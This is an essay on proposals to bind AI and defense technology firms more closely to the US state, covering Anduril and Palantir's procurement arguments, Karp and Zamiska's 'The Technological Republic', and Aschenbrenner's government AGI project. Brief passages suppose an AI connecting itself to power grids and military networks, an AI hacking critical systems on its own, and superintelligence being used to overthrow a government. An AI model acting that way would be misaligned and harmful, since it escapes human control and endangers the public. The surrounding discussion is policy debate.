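# The Case for Joining AI Companies to the State: Karp, Anduril, Aschenbrenner and the AI Manhattan Project

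## Eisenhower's warning and the "arsenal of democracy" reply

In 1961 President Dwight D. Eisenhower warned of a "military-industrial complex", the union of a large standing military with a permanent arms industry, and of the political influence that comes with it. In the 2020s some American technology executives, researchers and government advisers have argued for a closer working union between the companies that build artificial intelligence and the national security state, which looks a lot like what he warned about. A convenient name for this is AI-state fusion, which covers everything from an ordinary supply contract to a research project that the government runs itself.

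Four proposals stand out:

- Executives at Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, and Palantir, which makes data analysis software, want the Pentagon to buy from companies that develop products with their own money and compete to sell them, a program Anduril calls rebuilding the "arsenal of democracy".
- Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that Silicon Valley's engineers have a duty to help defend the nation.
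- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would take charge of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people across all cognitive work, and argued that it should.
- The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in November 2024 that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first.

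### The two dangers

Eisenhower gave his warning in a televised farewell address on January 17, 1961, three days before he left office. He was a career soldier who had spent two terms slowing the push for more defense spending, according to the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*. He said that before the Second World War the country had no armaments industry, and that makers of plowshares could make swords "with time and as required". By 1961, three and a half million people worked in the defense establishment, and the country spent more on its military each year than all its corporations earned in net income. Eisenhower feared that the military and the arms industry together would gain "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" in the councils of government.

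The second danger concerned research. Eisenhower saw that the federal government paid for a growing share of it, and he worried that this money would come to dominate the nation's scholars. He also worried that public policy could become the captive of what he called a scientific-technological elite.

Eisenhower said the country could no longer risk improvising its defense in an emergency, and he spoke of an "imperative need" for the permanent arms industry. He did not propose to dismantle any of it, and looked to an alert and knowledgeable citizenry as the safeguard. In a less famous passage, he cautioned against the recurring temptation to see some spectacular and costly action as the miraculous solution to a crisis, giving a dramatic expansion of research as one example.

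Someone who wants AI companies closer to the state can cite Eisenhower's concession and argue that the need is imperative again, or argue that the permanent industry he reluctantly accepted was never the only option. Executives at Anduril and Palantir do some of both, but the second argument is more interesting.

### What the firms think went wrong

Franklin Roosevelt called the United States the "arsenal of democracy" in a radio address of December 1940, when he wanted American industry to arm Britain against Germany. Anduril borrowed the phrase for its 2022 manifesto. Trae Stephens, the company's co-founder and chairman, published a short version the same year, *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*. Christian Brose, its chief strategy officer, gave Congress a longer and more technical account in December 2024, in the *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*. Between those two publications,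 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told much the same story as Stephens and Brose in *The Defense Reformation*, eighteen theses modeled on Martin Luther's, which he later attached to a Senate *Statement by Shyam Sankar* (2025).

Robert McNamara, who came from Ford to run the Pentagon in the 1960s, introduced the Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System. Anduril's manifesto, in an extract in Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document*, argues that McNamara felt able to pursue efficiency and predictability because he did not expect any technological surprises from the Soviet Union. Sankar objects that the Pentagon needs two years to budget for a project, and he thinks it should be able to move money within two months. Stephens cites a Pentagon official's 2018 estimate that the United States took 16 years on average to turn an idea into a working capability, while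 China took less than seven.

In 1993, with the Cold War over, the secretary of defense invited the heads of the big contractors to a dinner, now known as the Last Supper, and told them that not all of their companies would survive. Mergers followed. Sankar counts 51 prime contractors (companies that deal with the government directly) before the dinner and five today. He is less concerned about the lost competition than about the loss of contractors that also had civilian customers. Chrysler once made cars and missiles, Ford made satellites until 1990, and General Mills, the cereal company, made artillery and guidance systems. Sankar writes that defense specialists received 6 percent of defense spending before the Berlin Wall fell and receive 86 percent now. The chart behind those figures covers only major weapon systems, so the claim is broader than the data, but the shift is still very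 large.

Sankar mostly blames the cost-plus contract for driving the commercial companies away. Under such a contract, the government repays a supplier's costs and adds a profit. Suppose a company expects to spend $100 million and negotiates a fee of $8 million. If its costs rise to $150 million, the government pays $158 million and the company still earns its $8 million. Under a fixed price of $108 million, it would lose $42 million, but if it did the job for $90 million, it would keep $18 million. Cost-plus removes both the penalty for overspending and the reward for saving. Brose adds that it gives contractors a reason to like what he calls "exquisite" weapons, which are elaborate and hard to make, because the difficulty keeps rivals out and the taxpayer covers the expense. Stephens puts the big defense companies' own research spending at 1 to 4 percent of revenue, compared with 10 to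 20 percent at major technology companies.

Sankar allows that cost-plus may be the right way to buy an aircraft carrier, but he thinks it is wrong for 95 percent of purchases. His favorite evidence is SpaceX, which he says spent $400 million developing a rocket that NASA had expected to cost $4 billion.

In this account, the country ends up unable to make weapons quickly. Brose told Congress that in war games against China the US military runs out of critical munitions in less than a week. The Pentagon's budget request for 2024 included 118 long-range anti-ship missiles and 34 Tomahawks. In the Second World War, Ford could build B-24 bombers on an assembly line at Willow Run because a bomber then had a lot in common with a car. Brose, who has weapons to sell, says no Ford plant could build today's B-21, whatever the emergency. Eisenhower made the same point when he said the country could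 no longer rely on makers of plowshares to produce swords in an emergency.

Mullins (2025), in *The Myths of the Last Supper*, disputes the most popular episode in this history. Margaret Mullins advised the deputy secretary of defense before she moved to Vanderbilt University. In a summary for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, she argues that the defense industry was already weak in the 1980s, that many other industries also consolidated in the 1990s, and that the Pentagon lost its capacity to surge production over half a century because officials kept choosing lower costs over spare capacity. Washington also tried to close the gap with the technology sector. The Clinton administration passed laws to make commercial buying easier, and every administration since has tried to narrow the gap, but it remains. If Mullins is right, the problem is less an excess of government than a shortage of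 people in government who know how to buy, and handing more of the initiative to companies could make it worse. Her account seems the better history, but it doesn't justify cost-plus contracting, and the firms' criticism of that practice is the strongest part of their case.

### The remedy

Anduril's founders wanted to develop products in-house and sell them off the shelf, according to Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*. The company decides what the military needs, pays to develop it, and offers the finished product at a fixed price, so its investors bear the loss if nobody buys it.

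Software is supposed to make the product cheap. Anduril builds everything around Lattice, a program that combines data from many sensors and lets machines act on it with little human help. Brose's example is air defense. The military has few trained operators, so it has traditionally given them a few very good, very expensive sensors. If software monitors the data, a larger number of mediocre commercial sensors can do the job. Anduril applies the same thinking to its hardware. Brose says the company can make nearly 90 percent of its products from commercially available components and materials. For one air vehicle, it forms the fuel tank with a process that toymakers use and the airframe with one that makes fiberglass bathtubs. Its uncrewed fighter, Fury, has a commercial engine, simple landing gear and mechanical fasteners that need no special training to fit.

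If ordinary factory workers can assemble a weapon, car and electronics companies can help produce it in large numbers during a war.

Sankar focuses more on the buyer. He traces the whole problem to monopsony, a market with a single customer, and wants the Pentagon to compete with itself. Several programs would work on the same task, and regional commanders would have perhaps 5 percent of the budget to spend on whichever military service serves them best. He also wants prime contractors to have civilian businesses, to subsidize their research and prove that they can survive outside the Pentagon's market.

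None of this resembles how Roosevelt's arsenal was built. In the *Statement of Brian Schimpf* (2023), Anduril's chief executive rejected the "massive new government organizations" and centralized industrial policy of the 1940s and asked a House subcommittee for market competition instead. The program still uses Roosevelt's slogan, but it rejects his centralized method and so also differs from the proposals for a government AGI project.

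### Does it answer Eisenhower?

Eisenhower accepted a permanent arms industry because improvising had become too dangerous. Brose and Sankar offer a real alternative to that industry, though neither is writing about Eisenhower. With his bathtub makers, Brose is trying to make improvising safe again. If weapons need only common parts and ordinary workers, the country has spare capacity it can call on in a war without paying to maintain it in peacetime. Sankar's preference for mixed companies serves a similar purpose. A company that sells mostly to civilians can survive losing a defense contract, so it should have less reason to fight for each one in Congress. At the Hudson Institute, he described the goal as getting back to an industrial base invested in freedom as well as prosperity.

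The plan even involves a small political sacrifice. Contractors have long spread their work across many states, which wins them support in Congress. Brose acknowledged this benefit but said Anduril would put as much production as possible under one roof, because a single site can shift people and machines between products.

Sankar's own account of history is a problem for this argument. He says that diversified companies like Chrysler and Ford made up the industrial base that won the Cold War. Eisenhower was looking at roughly the same industry in 1961, though the match is not exact because Sankar's data begin in 1977. Selling cars may have made Chrysler more efficient, but it did not prevent a military-industrial complex from forming.

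Anduril also fits awkwardly into Sankar's classification. It has concentrated on security work since its founding, which makes it another defense specialist in his terms. It builds weapons from commercial parts, which may well be a better way to build them, but its income still depends on governments buying them.

The remedy also risks Eisenhower's second danger. One of Stephens's principles is that companies should build to the mission, not to a specification. His models are Steve Jobs, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk, who pursued their own visions of the future when those around them disagreed. Sankar wants the same people to set requirements and deliver the product. He praises Admiral Hyman Rickover, the father of the nuclear navy, who held so many posts that he sometimes had to write to himself to request things. But Rickover was a public official. When a private company works out what the military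 needs and then sells it, the process has one fewer person whose job is to object.

### The record so far

Anduril's largest bet is Arsenal-1, a factory outside Columbus, Ohio. The company announced the idea in 2024 and planned to pay for it from a $1.5 billion private funding round, according to TWZ's *"Hyperscale" Weapons Factory Vision Outlined By Anduril*. Brose told Congress that at full production the factory would employ more than 1,500 people and produce tens of thousands of autonomous vehicles and weapons a year. The plan has since grown to $1 billion and 4,000 jobs, according to Stassis (2026), in *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*.

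Work on Fury began there in March 2026, three months early. The Air Force chose the aircraft for production in June, and the first one came off the line on July 27. Anduril says the line can make up to 150 a year, a figure that IMPO's *Anduril's First Fury Aircraft Rolls Off the Line at Ohio Facility* repeats. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril's New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* reported that in March the company had no orders for that many and would not say how many it had built. By October 19 it employed just over 300 people at the site, according to J News Network's *Anduril's Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026). Getting a new aircraft factory running ahead of schedule is impressive by this industry's standards, but it is not yet evidence for the more important claim of mass production.

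Brose also told Congress that Anduril was spending its own money, which is only partly true. Shillcock (2026) reported in *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* that the company received a $310 million grant from JobsOhio, the state's development corporation. Brose listed Anduril's rocket motor plant in Mississippi among the company's investments, but the plant has had federal money under the Defense Production Act since the month he testified, and ASDNews (2026) reported a second award. Eisenhower said that people felt the influence of the arms industry in every state house, and a state grant to a weapons factory is a fair example of how that influence starts.

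The Army has signed large agreements with both companies. Palantir's, from July 2025, merged 75 contracts into one with a ceiling of $10 billion over up to ten years, according to the U.S. Army (2025). Anduril's, from March 2026, merged more than 120 separate purchases and has a ceiling of $20 billion over ten years, according to the U.S. Army (2026). The Army has no obligation to spend either sum, though headlines tend to treat the ceilings as income. Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, told reporters "There's no money attached to it", as quoted by DroneXL (2026). The first order under Anduril's agreement was for $87 million, less than half a percent of the ceiling.

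Both agreements use fixed prices, as the reformers wanted. But Mathews (2026), in *A turning point at the Pentagon*, points out that established contractors have long worked under fixed prices, sometimes with poor results. Boeing took on the KC-46 tanker aircraft for between $4.4 billion and $4.9 billion and lost more than $7 billion on it. Boeing could absorb that loss, but a young company might not. By then Army units would depend on the company's products, so the government would be under pressure to rescue it and take back the risk that the fixed price was meant to move to the supplier.

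The Palantir agreement also drew exactly one bid, according to the contract notice in EnvZone's *$10B Contract Transitions Palantir's Existing Work Under Unified Army Agreement* (2025), as anyone would expect for a contract to buy Palantir's own products. Still, Stephens had complained in 2022 that nearly two-thirds of major weapons contracts had a single bidder, and this happens when the customer comes to rely on a product that only one company sells. Georgetown Law's *A Practical Policy Agenda for the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* explains that a government can be the only buyer and still be weak if it has few suppliers, lacks the technical data, and cannot credibly take its business elsewhere. Sankar, who focuses on monopsony, misses this problem almost entirely. The Army has promised that the Anduril agreement "will not substitute for competition" on future programs.

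Palantir does have the better claim to be a mixed company. In the third quarter of 2026, its US commercial revenue passed its US government revenue for the first time, on total revenue of $2.31 billion (Dina, *Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*, 2026). US commercial revenue was $984 million (24/7 Wall St., *Palantir Q3 2026*, 2026), so the US government supplied less than 43 percent of the total. By Sankar's figures, Lockheed Martin took 96 percent of its revenue from defense in 2023, and Boeing took 41 percent. Palantir therefore passes Sankar's test, but so does Boeing, which he cites as a prime contractor that cannot compete.

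Influence is harder to measure than revenue, but there are signs of it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in 2025 that the industrial base was "overly consolidated", a remark that reappears in the White House's *Strengthening the United States Defense Industrial Base* (2026). In November 2025 the Pentagon abolished what remained of McNamara's budgeting system, according to the Stanford Gordian Knot Center's *The Department of War Just Shot the Accountants and Opted for Speed*. Many people with no financial stake had wanted that for decades, so it would be wrong to credit two companies with it.

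In June 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. Palantir's $10 billion agreement followed about seven weeks later. The timing doesn't show that the commissions influenced the award, which mostly consolidated existing contracts. But a serving officer who is also a senior executive of a major supplier is a literal case of Eisenhower's "conjunction."

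### The charge of self-interest

Both companies stand to profit from most of what they recommend, and their executives do little to hide it. Sankar thinks the Pentagon should judge its small-business programs by how much market value the companies gain, which he calls wealth for Americans. The executives justify the profits by saying their companies put up the money first. Steckman told Mathews that Anduril's goal is "to take the risk out of the government's hands" and to hold companies accountable when they fail to deliver. Stephens promises that private research spending and more competition will save taxpayers billions. Some worry that the military will be locked in, or that a company might switch off its product in wartime. Sankar replies that ordinary contract terms can prevent this. Anduril's manifesto also calls for the Pentagon to reopen large programs to competition frequently, which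 would hurt Anduril once it holds such programs.

This is a pretty good answer to the charge of profiteering, since a company that loses its own money when it fails deserves more trust than one that bills for its mistakes. But it does not address Eisenhower's concern, which was about influence "sought or unsought". An honest, efficient supplier can gain too much influence as easily as a wasteful one. The promise about reopening programs is relevant to both concerns. Anduril's agreement with the Army can run until 2036, and whether the company still wants frequent competition as the incumbent will be better evidence of its commitment to that promise than anything it wrote as a challenger.

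## The Technological Republic: what Karp and Zamiska say engineers owe the nation

Karp and Zamiska (2025), in *The Technological Republic*, mostly blame Silicon Valley for its distance from the military, whereas Sankar, Brose and Stephens mostly blame the Pentagon. They think the country's best software engineers have wasted their talent on shopping, advertising and photo-sharing apps, and owe the nation something better. In the preface, Karp and Zamiska openly connect the book to their company, Palantir, calling the company's work the action and the book the beginnings of the theory.

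### The argument

The book ranges over honeybee swarms, improvisational theater and much else, but the central argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Silicon Valley grew out of a wartime and Cold War partnership with the federal government, especially the military.
2. It then turned to consumer products, and many of its best engineers now avoid military work.
3. AI will replace nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence.
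4. America's adversaries will build AI weapons whether or not America does.

Conclusion: Silicon Valley's "engineering elite" has an "affirmative obligation" to take part in the nation's defense.

An affirmative obligation is a duty to do something, rather than to avoid causing harm. An engineer who spends a whole career on food delivery apps and hurts nobody still fails to meet the one Karp and Zamiska describe.

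The Technological Republic is most detailed on the history of technologists working with the state. Fairchild, the parent of one of Silicon Valley's first semiconductor companies, built reconnaissance equipment for CIA satellites, and for a time Santa Clara County produced all of the Navy's ballistic missiles. The Air Force supported the psychologist Joseph Licklider's 1960 paper on cooperation between people and computers. Karp and Zamiska predict that aircraft carriers and fighter jets will become accessories to software in war. They complain that the Pentagon requested only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, or 0.2 percent of its proposed budget.

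### A Manhattan Project for the battlefield

Karp and Zamiska want the United States and its allies to launch a "new Manhattan Project" without delay. Aschenbrenner and the US-China Commission use the same comparison for AGI, but Karp and Zamiska mean weapons, such as targeting systems and swarms of drones and robots. Their book says the purpose is to "retain exclusive control of the most sophisticated forms of AI for the battlefield" (quoted in Hartung (2025), *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy—They’re Bloodthirsty*). In the adapted excerpt that the Free Press published in February 2025, they name no agency, budget or deadline for the project, so the excerpt reads more like a call for different priorities than a plan.

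Most of this goes back to an essay Karp wrote for the New York Times in July 2023, when more than 33,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) conceded that such worries were "not unjustified" and asked for guardrails on the ability of AI programs to connect themselves to power grids, military networks and air traffic control. But he rejected a pause, because adversaries would carry on without one. He already argued that engineers owed the nation a debt, which he called unpaid. The essay ends with the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged Roosevelt to explore building an atomic bomb and to keep in permanent contact with physicists. At that point Karp wanted only "a more intimate collaboration" between the state and technology companies. The call for a new Manhattan Project came later.

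### Google and Project Maven

Karp and Zamiska's best-known example of engineers failing in their duty is Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze satellite and other reconnaissance imagery. Google worked on it until 2018, when more than 3,000 employees signed a letter objecting to technology for military surveillance and "potentially lethal outcomes". The company then decided not to renew its contract.

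On Karp and Zamiska's premises, the employees were wrong even if they were sincere, because they enjoyed a peace that depended on the military they would not help, and their refusal could not stop other countries from building the same technology. It did not stop the United States either, since Palantir took over the work, as Fortune (2023) recalled. By 2026 AI was helping American forces strike targets in Iran "at unprecedented speed and scale", in the words of Jon Bateman, who conducted a Carnegie Endowment interview with the writer of a book on Maven.

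Maven is therefore a weaker example than it looks. The Pentagon lost one supplier and found another whose staff were more willing, which is roughly how things should work when employees are free to choose. The refusal would have done serious damage only if nearly everyone able to do the work had joined in. Karp and Zamiska could reply that this came uncomfortably close to happening in 2018, and that the country should not depend on one company being the exception. That is a fair reply, but it supports a duty on the industry as a whole, not on each engineer. Karp seems to accept this in practice, since he said in 2023 that Palantir employees unhappy with its military contracts should leave.

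Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told Tech Policy Press that the debate had lacked concrete examples of what AI was delivering on the battlefield. Google's employees knew little about the program they were judging, and the same is true of anyone who says those employees had a duty to build it.

### Is there a debt?

The complaint about consumer products was more accurate in 2018 than it is now. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in early 2024, and the Army has since commissioned executives from Meta and OpenAI. The years of commercial work were also useful to the military, since they produced the large language models that Karp and Zamiska now want for defense.

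Karp and Zamiska's history of state support is sound for the twentieth century, but they try to extend it to the founding, on the evidence that Jefferson designed sundials, Franklin studied electricity and Madison dissected a weasel. Quillette's reviewer agrees that the United States was born a technological republic. Alex Priou admires the book's patriotism but disagrees. He points out that the Constitution's patent clause protects the private rights of inventors and does not oblige them to work with the state. He thinks the partnership is a much later modification of the American system, and notes that Eisenhower coined the term "military-industrial complex". If Priou is right, Karp and Zamiska want to restore more or less the arrangement that Eisenhower warned about.

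Karp and Zamiska's history also supports a broader duty than the one they draw from it. They date the postwar partnership from a letter of November 1944, in which Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, to apply the lessons of military science in peacetime. Roosevelt's aims included public health and national welfare. Hartung, who studies the arms industry and detests the book, wants the best technical minds to work on affordable alternatives to fossil fuels and on preventing pandemics, and engineers who did so could consider their duty to the nation fulfilled.

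It is also unclear why today's engineers would owe anything beyond their taxes for contracts that other people received in the 1950s. The blogger scholarstage gives a stronger version of the claim in *Book Notes*, arguing that the engineers' fortunes depend on a civilization to which most of them feel no obligation, and that the nation should demand loyalty from those who prosper most. Robbins, in *The Technological Republic (Review)*, cites Adam Smith, who thought merchants were naturally indifferent to the nation. She thinks culture's job is to encourage them to put their wealth to national use.

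Karp and Zamiska's better argument is that engineers benefit from military protection now, which doesn't depend on who paid for what during the Cold War. But dentists benefit just as much, so Karp and Zamiska have to add that engineers have a rare skill the country urgently needs. The argument then rests on whether AI weapons are as important as they say, and hardly at all on the history of Silicon Valley.

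### Would AI deter anyone?

A threat deters only if the other side can foresee the harm, as Karp himself notes by quoting the game theorist Thomas Schelling. Nuclear weapons easily meet this condition because everyone has seen images of mushroom clouds, and Priou asks whether AI has any comparably visceral image. Software is also risky to demonstrate, because an adversary who learns how a system works can look for ways to defeat it. AI may well decide conventional wars without replacing the bomb as the ultimate deterrent, since a country that lost a drone battle would still have its nuclear weapons.

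Hartung doubts that it will decide even those. He recalls the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam, Reagan's missile shield and the networked warfare of the Gulf War, technologies that in his account failed to work as advertised, met cheap countermeasures, or mattered less than morale and local knowledge. This is a good reason for caution, and Eisenhower had a similar worry about miraculous solutions. But the record so far does not justify Hartung's flat prediction that AI weapons will do no better.

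The claim that adversaries will build AI weapons regardless is probably true, at least of China, but it is a problem for the new Manhattan Project because it means America cannot have exclusive control of them. Hartung makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, which nine countries now have. Karp and Zamiska could make the weaker, more reasonable claim that America should always have the best AI weapons. But while the original Manhattan Project could finish once it had a bomb, staying ahead has no end point and would require something very like Eisenhower's permanent arms industry.

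A race also makes it harder to keep people in charge of the weapons. Hartung quotes Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary under President Biden: "If you have a human in the loop, you will lose." In 2023 Karp wanted to ensure that the machine stayed subordinate to its creator, but he did not explain how to do that against an opponent who has stopped trying to control its own machines.

### Who speaks for the nation?

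In *The Technological Republic*, engineers are also obliged to help decide what the nation wants. They are to help articulate a "national project", meaning an account of what the country values and stands for. According to the RevDem review *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025), Karp and Zamiska build on the philosopher Michael Sandel and ask what unites Americans beyond a commitment to liberalism.

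The reviewer for Econlib asks what role a partnership between engineers and political leaders would leave for everyone else. Priou similarly finds a lot in the book about how technologists should organize a start-up and very little about how a republic should organize its people. The Bulwark's reviewer was more troubled by the political leaders. Soon after the book came out, President Trump and Vice President Vance berated Ukraine's president in the White House, and the reviewer wondered whether the West's nominal leader still stood for liberty and democracy. Karp and Zamiska want engineers to defend both the United States and "the West", and don't expect the two to conflict.

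In April 2026 Palantir posted *The Technological Republic, in brief* (2026), a 22-point summary of the book, explaining that it gets asked about the book a lot. The summary opens with the claim that Silicon Valley owes the country a "moral debt". It then repeats the book's sentence about an affirmative obligation, keeping the defense of the nation but leaving out the part about articulating a national project. The next two points call for a rebellion against "the tyranny of the apps" and say that free email is not enough. The shorter version of the duty is easier to defend because it no longer gives engineers a special role in deciding what the country stands for, but it also leaves them less to say about the purposes they serve.

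The opening chapter presents Eisenhower as a man of action. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the physicist Hans Bethe came to the White House, and within an hour there was agreement on how to revive the American space program. "You see that this is done," Eisenhower told an aide, and NASA was founded the next year. Karp and Zamiska admire the speed of the response and the trust between politicians and scientists. They tell the story without mentioning Eisenhower's later warning about a scientific-technological elite.

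Karp and Zamiska come closest to an answer in the preface, where they admit that the blending of business and national purpose "makes many uneasy" and reply that "purity comes at a cost". Their premises allow a fuller reply. A powerful technical elite exists whether or not it works for the government, and it had even less reason to consider the public interest when it was building apps. A government that cannot deliver security and economic growth also loses its legitimacy, a point they take from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. So it is safer to tie the elite to public purposes and make it argue in the open. Karp and Zamiska do say that people who build important technology have a responsibility to "expose and defend their views".

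Eisenhower, who relied on an alert and knowledgeable citizenry, would probably have approved of that last part, and Karp lives up to it. But voters can know what a contractor's chief executive thinks and still have no way to limit his influence. The American Conservative's reviewer does little to ease that concern, describing Palantir's whole reason for existing as bringing Silicon Valley into the military-industrial complex.

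### May a company refuse?

Google left Maven altogether. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 is a harder case, because Anthropic was willing to work with the military. It objected to the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the dispute went to court. Bateman described it as a fight over whether officials like Hegseth or companies like Anthropic will control military AI.

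According to Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon threatened Karp's own company, which gave him a stake in the outcome. Karp later said there was "never a sense" that the Pentagon would use AI products for domestic surveillance, Mathews (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*. If he is right, Anthropic's limit on surveillance would not have restricted the Pentagon in practice, and the fight makes more sense as a dispute about whether a supplier should have a veto at all.

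The book gives each side some support. Karp and Zamiska write that Silicon Valley could not have risen without the protection of individual rights against "state encroachment". If engineers owe a debt for that protection, refusing to help the state spy on its citizens looks like one way to repay it. Karp and Zamiska are much closer to the Pentagon on autonomous weapons, because they think somebody will build them and that it should be America.

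Karp also accepts that companies can make moral choices about customers. In 2023 he boasted that Palantir never had to pull out of Russia because it was never there. Turning away a foreign customer is easier to justify than telling one's own elected government how it may use a product. Still, a refusal is fairly harmless when the government can buy something similar elsewhere, as it could after Google left Maven. It becomes a problem when only one or two companies can supply what the military needs, because their executives then start to set military policy according to their own consciences. Aschenbrenner would deal with this by putting the most powerful AI under a government chain of command.

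### Paying the debt in stock

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a different way for AI companies to repay society. Benzinga reported that his bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and put the proceeds in a federal fund. The returns would eventually go to Americans, according to Fortune (2026). Trump was also open to partial public ownership and told reporters that a partnership "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

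Sanders argues that the public should share the wealth from AI because AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge. Karp and Zamiska make a similar argument. All three claim that companies have grown rich on something they did not create and owe something back. That claim leaves open what the companies owe, so someone who accepts it could demand shares in them as easily as weapons from them.

Karp responded in early June by telling CNBC that full nationalization of AI companies was coming and that in two years people would wonder why Sanders had asked for only 50 percent, according to The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*. He had spent six months privately warning AI executives about this, and most had dismissed him. He wanted them to talk openly about AI's risks to society instead of relying on lobbyists, so that politicians who did not understand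 the technology would not intervene aggressively.

This doesn't mean that Karp wants nationalization. In July he urged the Trump administration not to ban open models, whose weights anyone can download, and said that Europe had "regulated itself out of business", according to Moriarty (2026), in *Palantir CEO warns US against Europe's AI regulation path*. Palantir had just published nine points on "AI sovereignty", which advise institutions to keep their own data and control the weights of the models they use. The document is plainly a sales pitch, as Constantin (2026) called it in *Palantir's 'AI sovereignty' manifesto takes aim at the labs*, but the advice may still be good. In November Karp told investors that sovereign AI was dividing every institution into haves and have-nots, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp* (2026). This sovereignty belongs to Palantir's customers, which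 include private companies as well as governments.

In June Karp expected an angry public to force nationalization on the AI companies. On September 17 he told CNBC instead that the companies themselves wanted it, according to *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability* (Novak, 2026). He thought they faced unlimited liability for the disasters they warned about and for absorbing their clients' data, and that only the government could protect them. They would have to say "Nationalize us, please", and perhaps hand over half the business. He expected this to destroy much of their value, and said he did not know whether the White House would agree to it.

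The hosts asked how the companies would describe such liabilities in an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Karp replied that there might never be one, but added that "maybe there will be". Mark (2026) was still circulating Karp's comments about nationalization on November 12, in *Alex Karp on AI regulatory capture*. Anthropic had already said it planned to go public in 2026, as Novak noted, and it went public later in November.

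Karp had hedged, so he wasn't exactly wrong. But Anthropic's choice to sell shares counts against his theory that the companies saw the state as their only option, unless the investors were what he called "the mark", the poker player who doesn't know he is being cheated. His June forecast about public anger has until 2028 to come true and seems more plausible. The share of Gen Z respondents who were angry about AI rose nine percentage points in a year, according to Fortune.

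## Aschenbrenner's government project to build superintelligence

Karp began publicly predicting nationalization in June 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a milder version of the forecast two years earlier, and he also thought the government should step in. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, until OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that Axios called "massive" and "provocative" in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He had already founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) identifies as Situational Awareness LP.

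He expects Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, which would please most investors in AI. But a government takeover could ruin the labs' shareholders, so it is hard to say whether he would gain or lose money from the project.

### The forecast

In *The Project*, the fourth chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner claims that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028, whether people like it or not. He calls this his main claim, but he also argues that such a project is the least bad way to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the most capable humans.

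Aschenbrenner's model for the first claim is the response to Covid. He expects Washington to do too little about AI and then a great deal at once, perhaps after an AI hacks critical systems on its own or officials discover Chinese spies inside the labs. In late February 2020 almost nobody in authority took the virus seriously, but within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his early research, and an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months before the full effort began in December 1941.

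He calls the result The Project and says it could be literal nationalization but need not be. He imagines the leading labs merging more or less voluntarily and entering a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. Their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, so he suggests that the Senate confirm The Project's key officials.

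Allies would join under something like the Quebec Agreement. In that secret pact, Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. After the most dangerous period, companies would be free to develop civilian uses, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology to build the 707.

Covid is a weaker precedent than Aschenbrenner thinks. The government spent heavily on vaccines in 2020, but it paid rival drug companies to develop them rather than merging them. A government will almost certainly get involved in a technology this powerful, but it is much less certain that it will combine the work in a single project. The forecast is also vague, because if a contract like Lockheed's is enough to fulfill it, Aschenbrenner could claim success in almost any future in which the Pentagon buys a lot of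 AI. Whether the AI companies merge and whether the work moves to a secure site are better tests of the forecast.

The forecast is not entirely neutral either, because a prediction that officials read and repeat can help bring about what it predicts, especially when its author adds that an earlier start would be better. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, says the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence had circulated in Silicon Valley for years and reached the mainstream with Aschenbrenner's essay.

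### Who should command it?

Karp and Zamiska want engineers to help decide what the nation stands for, while Aschenbrenner is more worried about what a few of the companies that employ them could do to the country.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence will be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon in existence. Democracies put their weapons under elected governments, but if a startup builds this one, its chief executive will control it. Aschenbrenner thinks it quite plausible that the executive could overthrow the US government, and would not need the staff to cooperate because AI would have replaced most of them by then. He has little confidence in lab boards, saying that the labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time they were tested. He is presumably referring to the OpenAI board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and had him back within days.

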